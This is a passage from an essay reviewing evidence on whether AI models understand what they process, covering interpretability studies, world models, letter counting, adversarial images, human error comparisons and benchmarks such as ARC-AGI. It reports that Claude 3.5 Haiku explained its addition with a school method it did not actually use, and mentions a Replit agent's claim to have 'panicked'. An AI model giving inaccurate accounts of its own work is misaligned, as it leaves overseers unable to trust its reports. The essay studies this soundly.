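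Nobody knows in advance which facts to look for in a large language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing part of it with 30 million units called "features". Each feature is active for something people can often recognise, such as a word or a topic. The researchers traced which features activated which others, then tested the results by editing the original model.

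Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Memorising a similar sentence could also have produced "Austin", but when they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". LOOK-UP has no intermediate step that anyone could edit like this. Alongside this reasoning, the model also had a shortcut that led more directly from Dallas to Austin.

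In a medical example, a prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests. The prompt activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that it did not name, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder disorder.

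These edits are good evidence that the model sometimes combines facts through meaningful intermediate steps, but they don't show how often it does. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. Even those explanations cover a small part of what the model does.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random wanderings. Nearly every turn the networks gave was legal, and the first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

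The team then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different streets, both can take the same onward routes. The networks often accepted an onward route for one taxi and rejected it for the other.

The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, adding a street only when a direction did not fit the real streets. This map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional errors in using a correct map might produce similar results, so they also drew a map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the same rate. It looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

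Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the activations of the same random-route network. They could reliably read the taxi's current corner from the activations for almost every intersection. They also edited the activations to move the taxi, in effect, to a different corner next to its destination. In 200 trials, the network gave the right turn from the new corner 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted a random corner. The map of the streets was less complete. The team recovered the correct next corner from a starting corner and a direction for 89 per cent of moves by one method and 77 per cent of streets by another.

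The network made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of its current intersection. It stores about 4,500 intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the network may give a turn that is legal only at another one. These errors aren't random, which may be why the map drawn from its directions looked worse than the one with random errors.

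When the team kept strengthening the signal for the correct corner, the share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on rides with forced detours rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so errors in tracking location may not be the network's only problem.

The network trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measures.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
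|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Score for treating routes to the same place alike (a true map scores 1) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes when three quarters of turns were likely to be forced detours | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections that a probe identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The last row comes from Beckmann and colleagues and the others from the original study. The original study's probe identified the current corner in 91 per cent of examples even for the shortest-route network, so the last row may exaggerate that network's weakness. But the detour results also suggest that it is the weaker of the two, although it performed very well until detours forced it off its route. A driver who knows the city but loses track of where he is makes some of the same wrong turns as one who has only memorised routes. The random-route network resembles the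 first driver, and the shortest-route network resembles the second.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two bodies as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network can find this law by learning to predict orbits. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

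The team then trained the network further to predict forces and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a simpler system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

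A formula search returns a formula even when the data follow no law, so the network does not necessarily contain five laws of gravity. But it clearly did not apply a single correct law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones, and the network never fully learned which intervals were close together. Without accurate distances, it could not compute the force.

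Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. A network that received up to 100 earlier positions represented the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited a network to the last two positions, *R*² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to estimate a planet's location and velocity, from which Newton's laws give its next position, but fitting an ellipse to them is hard.

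The network with more positions had learned something like Kepler's laws, and it predicted orbits better than the Newtonian network. It lacked the deeper explanation but had a coherent model of the orbits. This finding doesn't apply to the original network, whose representation of space was poor. The new experiments also used simpler data, and they probed the networks' internal states without editing them, so they don't establish that the networks used the quantities they represented.

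### Whether language models keep track of a chessboard

Small networks trained on chess moves also develop a representation of the board, according to research cited in *Beyond World Models*. General language models seem to do worse. The blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), with a summary written by Claude, discusses results from ChessBench, which has language models play chess. The best model in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was rated 1149, about the level of a casual player, and lost up to 8.5 per cent of its games by making an illegal move. Claude Opus made legal moves 8 per cent of the time, rising to 73 per cent when it was given a list of them.

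The post concludes that the models do not maintain an adequate internal board. The list of legal moves is poor evidence for this, because it removes the need to work out how the pieces can move, as well as reminding a model where they are. A model that is given the list and still makes an illegal move 27 per cent of the time must have some other problem, since every move on it is legal.

A better test is to have the model state the position itself. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which language models receive a list of moves and must give the exact final board. The paper also introduces a collection of 10 million games for training networks to state the whole position after every move. A model that gets the board right and then makes an illegal move has kept track of the pieces but misapplied the rules. If it gets the board wrong, it may still represent the position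 accurately but fail to state it, and researchers would have to look inside the network to find out.

### The letters in "strawberry"

Chatbots became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that they don't receive letters. GPT-4o's software splits the word into the tokens "str", "raw" and "berry", according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), and the network receives a number for each. It can learn a token's letters only indirectly, for example from text in which people spell words out. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to count the r's in each of 7,790 words, it often failed.

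Tokens are probably not the whole explanation. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) found that the number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether seven models counted its letters correctly (an average correlation of −0.05). Accuracy was more closely related to the length of the word (−0.21) and to how often the letter occurred (−0.31), falling as either increased. Tokens mattered more when models had to find a letter's position, which was harder if the letter was inside a long token. All seven models used tokens, though, so the comparison can't show how well they would count if they received individual letters.

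In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the letter count inside small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had to answer immediately, and the correct answers were divided equally between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". Yet the researchers could use probes to read the correct count from the early and middle layers, and they traced the errors to a few components near the end of the network that made the right answer less likely. They conclude that the models often compute the answer and then suppress it. However, the probes were trained on correct counts and needed only information about letters from the models, so they may have done some of the counting themselves.

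The error has almost no bearing on whether a model understands the word "strawberry". Someone who has only ever heard the word could miscount its letters and still know all about the fruit. The error could show a poor grasp of the request, because anyone who can spell a word and understands what counting its letters means can work out the answer. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports that a Gemma 2 model correctly spelled 97.4 per cent of 814 single-token words. Datta and colleagues tested a model of the same family and size, but did not let it spell the word first. Their result therefore shows that the model could not count letters in one step, and most people would also want to go through a long word letter by letter.

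### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave the right answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got there, the model did not describe the method they had found inside it, but wrote that it had used the one taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

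The model learned to add and to explain addition from different training signals. To predict an explanation, it had to match how people describe their methods, but it didn't have to describe its own activations. Its account is therefore poor evidence of how it works, as is the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

The model's explanation is false as an account of how it got the answer, but it correctly describes a valid way to add, and the answer is right. The error is therefore evidence that the model lacks accurate information about itself, rather than an understanding of addition. The model has also learned something about addition that a table of worked examples would not contain, because it applies the same piece of arithmetic to sums and to journal volumes. The features for adding 6 and 9 were active when it predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*.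 That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. Substituting the features for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

### Dominoes and prime numbers

An accurate internal model may not be enough for understanding, even if the network uses it. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* that human-like understanding requires more than representing objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They don't claim that AI systems cannot understand.

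Their main example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that stand up again after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, someone puts 641 dominoes in the input row and tips the first. Chains of dominoes then test possible divisors. One stretch falls only if a divisor exists, and it never falls. A system that tracked every domino could predict this perfectly and, if asked why the stretch stayed standing, could reply that no neighbouring domino fell. But the explanation that makes sense of the whole pattern is that 641 is prime. Because such a system would make no prediction errors, only a different kind of question could reveal what it was missing.

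Gupta and Pruthi find the same gap in mathematics and physics. Someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Someone can also picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

Defenders of the theory could reply that a world model can include abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because defenders could explain away any failure by adding another state. They also call the reply circular, because it builds the understanding into the states in advance.

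That is a fair objection to a theorist who adds states at will, but researchers can look for an abstract state in a particular network, and they may not find it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas and pre-eclampsia when neither was in the prompt, and it was possible that editing those features would have no effect. Someone could likewise train a network on the domino computer, look for a feature that represents primality, and test whether changing it alters the predictions for the last stretch. If the same feature also helped the network with ordinary arithmetic, it would be hard to argue that the network only tracked dominoes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models used mainly for prediction from those meant to expose the mechanisms behind a situation, and the domino tracker is plainly the predictive kind.

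Bohr's theory is a harder case for this reply. A network could represent the fact that Bohr wanted to explain the light atoms give off without being able to use that fact, for example to work out which part of the theory would be unnecessary if atoms gave off light at every frequency. Finding the fact inside the network would therefore not settle whether it understood the theory. We would also have to test it with such questions. This is closer to Freeborn's view that understanding takes both an adequate internal model and reliable use of it.

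## How people's errors compare

A native English speaker may accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday". Nobody concludes that she doesn't know the past tense of "swim", because she usually gets it right. Following Noam Chomsky, linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what she does with that knowledge on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it mainly to image classifiers, arguing that a machine's failure shows a lack of competence only if the test did not obstruct the machine in some other way.

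### What makes a test fair

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had trouble telling whether a failure shows a lack of competence or has some other cause. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object that seems to float in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall but have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but this may be only because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

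Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, such as blurry eyesight, or giving people a machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Sometimes a fair test instead needs different materials for people and machines. In one experiment, people recognised objects in small pieces of photographs until the pieces shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy collapsed, while the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen pieces that suited people. When another team chose pieces that suited the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

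Some failures remain even in a fair test. Researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The shapes were easy to see and there were only two possible answers, but all nine networks did little or no better than guessing. For one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Firestone concludes that networks of this now-old design lacked the competence to make this judgment.

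A defender of any system could use his rule as an excuse and blame a failure on the test. The claim about infants is convincing because they succeeded on a different test. Some vision-language models meet the same standard with altered animals, since they counted legs much better after seeing worked examples.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people who answered the car wash question chose to walk, which is a good reason for caution in making such comparisons.

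### Guessing a machine's label

Some computer-made patterns look meaningless to people, but a network confidently labels them "bagel" or "pinwheel". A person might call such a picture an orange blob, whereas the network has to choose one of its 1,000 labels. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, restricted people's choices in a similar way. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess its label. In the first of eight experiments, participants chose between the machine's label and the label of another picture. They picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of them did better than chance.

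In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that the share of participants who beat chance is a misleading measure. With 48 labels to choose from, about 90 per cent of participants beat chance, but they needed to match the machine on only two of 48 pictures to do so. By the same measure, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would seem to agree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

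| Pictures and choice of labels | Average agreement with the machine | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures to match to a label | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, two labels | 73% | 50% |
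| Objects with a misleading surface texture, two labels | 60% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then chose ten of the patterns and replaced the random wrong labels with ones that fitted the picture's colours or shapes. For example, a network had labelled an orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People's agreement with the network fell from 49.8 to 28.5 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The network had been more than 99 per cent confident when choosing from all 1,000 labels. People seem to have used simple clues to rule out unlikely labels, and these clues did not lead them to the network's answer.

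Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that their participants probably did not recognise most of the pictures as objects, and suggest that the network didn't either. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but the network can only pick the nearest label. This is a reasonable defence of a network that labels a meaningless pattern "bagel", but it doesn't excuse labelling an altered photograph of a school bus "ostrich", since the right label was available.

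### Small changes that sway people

People may also be slightly sensitive to the alterations that fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, some of which had an artificial retina that blurs a picture much as the eye does. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each and had them choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations shifted each pixel by 32 of the 255 steps of brightness. People could see the change, but it did not make a cat look like a dog to someone with time to look.

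Any visible noise might make a brief glimpse harder to interpret, so as a control the researchers turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture, which made it almost harmless to networks. Of 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the original alteration than with the control. In another test, neither label was right. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half the time, they chose the label that the picture had been altered towards.

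The effect on people's accuracy was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and number of people, and estimates that the alterations added 4 to 9 percentage points to people's error rate. In Elsayed and colleagues' tests, the alterations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time against networks they had not been designed to fool.

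Veerabadran and colleagues also ran experiments with no time limit and smaller changes. In one, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph. For example, one copy might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", though the photograph showed neither. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people tended to choose the first, and when asked about a truck, they tended to choose the second. A preference for the clearer picture could not explain this, because both questions used the same pictures.

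When the alteration changed brightness by no more than two steps, people chose the copy it favoured 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network. Across all the sizes tested, up to 16 steps, people averaged roughly 56 per cent. The patterns that change a network's answer therefore have some meaning to people, but very little influence on them. People made few errors when they had to name what was in a single altered picture.

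### Whether people and networks fail on the same pictures

Two observers with equal accuracy may be wrong about entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency to detect this. If the observers are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on a proportion

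*c*₀ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

of the pictures. If the actual proportion is *c*, error consistency is

κ = (*c* − *c*₀)/(1 − *c*₀).

For example, two observers who each get 80 of 100 pictures right would be expected by chance to be both right or both wrong on 68 of them. If the actual number is 84, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of zero means they share no more errors than chance would produce, and a κ of one means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

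Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks with people on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The networks resembled one another more than people resembled one another. But the networks' consistency with people was close to zero on the line drawings and the conflicting pictures.

Later networks are closer to people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.43 between people and 0.28 between people and a version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text. Blurring the pictures before giving them to the network raised its score to 0.37. The people had seen each picture for only 200 milliseconds, and in that time the eye and early stages of vision let through little fine detail. The blurring filter had been chosen for its score, but one based on measurements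 of human sight worked almost as well (0.365).

Over half of the gap disappeared without any change to the network, which supports Firestone's advice to give machines human limits. Blurring also lowered the network's accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent, the same as people's. This may explain some of the improvement, because observers with similar accuracy can reach higher scores.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted pictures by how hard people found them. Vision-language models were the most consistently humanlike, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. On moderately difficult pictures, though, when a model and a person were both wrong, several models chose the same wrong label nearly as often as two people did. *LAION-C* (2025) found error consistency between 0.15 and 0.45 on a newer set of pictures,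 but only one person judged each picture, so these scores can't be compared with the consistency between people.

A low error consistency score suggests that a network recognises objects differently from people, but not that it recognises them less well. Two good radiologists may miss different tumours. A network that made no errors would score zero, since it would share none of people's errors.

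### Moses, hens and snakes

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know that the ark was Noah's. In this error, called the Moses illusion, people understand the words but don't check every part of the question against what they know. The car wash error may be similar, although in that case the question doesn't state the overlooked fact.

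Beliefs can also interfere with logic. In the argument "All birds lay eggs; hens lay eggs; therefore hens are birds", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow, as replacing "hens" with "snakes" shows. The tendency to accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable is called belief bias. In an experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), people accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10 per cent of those with unbelievable ones.

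*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen et al., 2024) compared people and language models on arguments of this kind and two other reasoning tasks. Both were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also plausible in the real world. They were less alike on the Wason task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. People did much worse than the models and made different kinds of errors.

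If belief bias doesn't show that people are incapable of logic, then belief bias alone can't show that models are. But people and models may have the bias for different reasons. Models learn from text that people wrote, and could have picked up the bias from it.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the Moses illusion as a model for one kind of chatbot error. They call a confident wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly when they change the wording of the question, the instructions or the way its words are sampled, without adding any information. If the model never answers correctly or expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation" and infer that the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't access it. Existing methods for reducing errors worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which supports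 the distinction.

This test of competence is easy to pass, because a single right answer is enough. A model that guessed correctly one time in ten would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of being right at least once in 30 attempts. For questions classed as semantic illusions, the typical success rate over 30 rewordings was only 17 per cent for a Gemma model and 13 per cent for a Llama model. Someone who falls for the Moses illusion would probably answer "Noah" nearly every time if asked who built the ark. Some of the models' semantic illusions may therefore reflect weak knowledge or lucky guesses, rather than a failure to use knowledge the model has.

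### Hints, second attempts and prediction

We forgive the Moses error because we expect people to correct it after a hint. Hints often work on models too. For example, a pointed follow-up question led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correct its car wash answer.

Extra time does not consistently reduce errors. With no time limit, people generally named the animals in Elsayed and colleagues' altered pictures correctly. But when Veerabadran and colleagues showed people altered pictures of cats and dogs without a time limit, they made errors 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for the upside-down control. Models can use extra time to reason for longer, try again or review a draft. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models repeated 64 to 83 per cent of their errors when given a second try at clicking on the right places in an image. Reviewing their own lists of what was on a computer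 screen did not improve the lists overall, because the models kept true and false entries at nearly the same rate. Review helped two of three models on a counting test. On 20 other screens, GPT-6.1's default reasoning setting made its answers worse, mostly by adding items that were not there.

Models often repeat the same wrong answer as well. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had six models follow paths through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 per cent of the time. Such errors are not random slips like "swimmed", and could come from a lack of competence or from a constant obstacle, such as poor image processing. People might also repeat many of their errors on these tasks, but neither study reports retesting them in the same way.

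Other people's errors are often easy to predict. A pupil who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 is 2/5, because she adds the top numbers and the bottom numbers, will probably say that 1/4 + 1/5 is 2/9. Mercier (2026) found that people accurately predicted how well another person would do at arithmetic from limited information about that person. There is less evidence on how well people can predict a machine's errors. Zhou and Firestone's experiments tested this directly for image classifiers. With 48 labels to choose from, people guessed the machine's answer only 10 per cent of the time.

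If a model fails repeatedly on one question, a user can predict that it will fail on that question again, but may not know which other questions to avoid. This unpredictability makes the model risky to rely on. It is weaker evidence that the model lacks comprehension, because we predict people's errors partly by imagining what we would do in their place.

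## Whether the errors disappear in newer models

LOOK-UP has no answer for a fall of 2.5 seconds. Adding that entry to its table would fix the error, but the program would still fail at 2.6 seconds. Giving it EQUATION's formula would fix both. A language model's old mistakes can disappear in either way, so a right answer to a famous trick question is weak evidence of comprehension. Following one kind of error over several years, while changing the questions, is more informative.

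Whether the errors disappear also bears on whether networks trained in today's ways can ever understand what they process. If a network makes an error because it lacks something that such training can't supply, more training may hide the error, but it should reappear in some form when the questions change. An error that comes from missing data or an unpractised skill should fade with more training.

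### The trophy and the suitcase

In his 1972 thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd used two versions of a sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they [feared/advocated] violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen when the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators when it is "advocated". In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, now called Winograd schemas, as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test.

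*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how the test's designers tried to keep out shortcuts. They excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills can't be pregnant. They also excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that ignored the word that differed between the two, for example by always picking the nearest noun, would be right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it would average 50 per cent.

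In a 2016 contest, no system did much better than that. Kocijan's system reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019, and by November another team had reached 90.1 per cent with a language model fine-tuned on similar problems. Yet Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's designers, conclude that solving the schemas does not show that a system can reason with common sense.

They were not simply raising the standard because machines had met it. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis by email that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and do nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Others made similar objections while machines were still failing. But if a narrow skill is enough to pass, the failures of 2016 may have shown only that machines lacked that skill.

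Keisuke Sakaguchi's team, which had reached 90.1 per cent on the original test, also collected about 44,000 new problems, called WinoGrande, and removed many that could be solved by word association. Their best model scored 79.1 per cent on these, compared with 94 per cent for people. Word associations had probably helped it on the original test, but it still scored well above chance with most of them removed. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande. The rise looks more like an improving skill than memorised answers.

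One proposal for a stricter test was to make systems explain their choices. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that free-form explanations would be harder to grade. They might also mislead the grader. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a textbook explanation of an addition it had done another way.

### Old blunders on new models

In early 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus published a list of blunders by GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. For example, when completing a sentence about adding one trophy to two others on a table, it gave the total as five. Later that year, he and Davis published a similar list for GPT-3. In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander tried the GPT-2 questions on a newer version of GPT-3 and got mostly sensible answers.

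The questions had been on the internet for two years by then, so the newer model might have learned from them. New questions of the same kind can help settle this. A model that only memorised the published answers should do much worse on the new questions than on the old ones, while one that acquired the skill should do about as well on both.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tried this in 2024 with GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems that Apple's researchers had turned into templates. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, and these tended to be the models that could best predict the wording of the old ones. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so memorised answers can't explain much of their progress on school maths.

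This method has a weakness, though, because a developer can generate a huge number of similar problems and train a model on them. The model will then do well on new problems of that type without improving at anything else.

### Coloured grids

The ARC-AGI team believes this has happened to its series of tests. François Chollet introduced the first, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, and the best entry in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent.

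ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out. In May, OpenAI's o3 scored 53.0 per cent on the first test and 3.0 per cent on the second, as *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports. The new tasks were also harder for people, who needed about 300 seconds for each instead of 30, which makes the drop weaker evidence of memorising. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 98.5 per cent on the first and 95.8 per cent on the second.

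In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects that developers had trained their models on a dense sample of such tasks, by accident or on purpose. The tasks represent each colour by a number. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The model's training data must have included the format, but this doesn't prove that it included the rules, which the foundation keeps private.

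Repeated attempts can also inflate the top score without any training. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that contestants ran about 10,000 evaluations on ARC-AGI-1 over four years. Suppose a hidden test has 100 tasks, and 10,000 independent programs each have a 50 per cent chance of solving each task. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best will be about 69 per cent. Real entries resemble one another, so luck would raise the top score by less.

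### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with simple video games that have no stated rules or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, takes one action at a time, and has to discover what the actions do and how to win. Most of the games are private, and the designers deliberately made these different from the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished, so its report that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that every person can.

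A player's score on a level is the square of *h*/*a*, where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and *a* is the number the player used. A player that needs twice as many actions as that person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs fewer can earn only a small bonus. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the person.

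Frontier models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent in March 2026. These scores are too low to be explained by slow play alone, since a model that finished every level just before the cut-off would have scored about 4 per cent. The models must have left most levels unfinished. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score, so a model could get 0.5 per cent by finishing only the first level, as efficiently as a person, in one game out of 13.

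The scores then rose quickly.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The foundation also made its scoring more lenient. It used to compare models with the second-best human player, which rewarded luck, and now uses a baseline closer to typical play. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains the reasons for the change. But a change in how efficiency is scored can't explain much of the rise, because the early models had finished so few levels.

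The two columns show how much a score can depend on the test's setup. After each turn in the standard setup, the model loses any reasoning it didn't write in its reply. The other setup keeps that reasoning and summarises it when it grows too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that keeping and summarising the reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly fivefold. Chollet accepted these settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for this test and offers them to all developers who use its models. A person who forgot most of their thoughts after every move would do badly too, so the lower score reflects this loss of reasoning more than the model's competence.

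The way GPT-6 Astra played is better evidence of understanding than its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote itself notes, in its own compact algebraic shorthand, on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves had to come next. In the standard setup, it had to rely on these notes for later moves because it kept almost nothing else from earlier turns. When its reasoning was kept as well, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, which it could hardly have done by trying moves at random.

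OpenAI might have trained the model on many similar games. The foundation tries not to reward this, but it can't inspect the training data. In its early trials, researchers wrote software to help existing models play, using three public games as examples, then tried it on others. The improvement could be narrow. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on a whole set of private games, so if that score came from practice on similar ones, the practice must have taught the model something general about working out the rules of a game.

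The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The speed of the change matters more for the question of comprehension. In March it would have been reasonable to cite ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that language models couldn't form an accurate picture of an unfamiliar situation, but about six months later that argument no longer held.

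### Measuring an uneven profile

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how jagged, or uneven, a model's abilities are. For each task *i*, they compare the model's score *x* with the average μ and standard deviation σ of people's scores:

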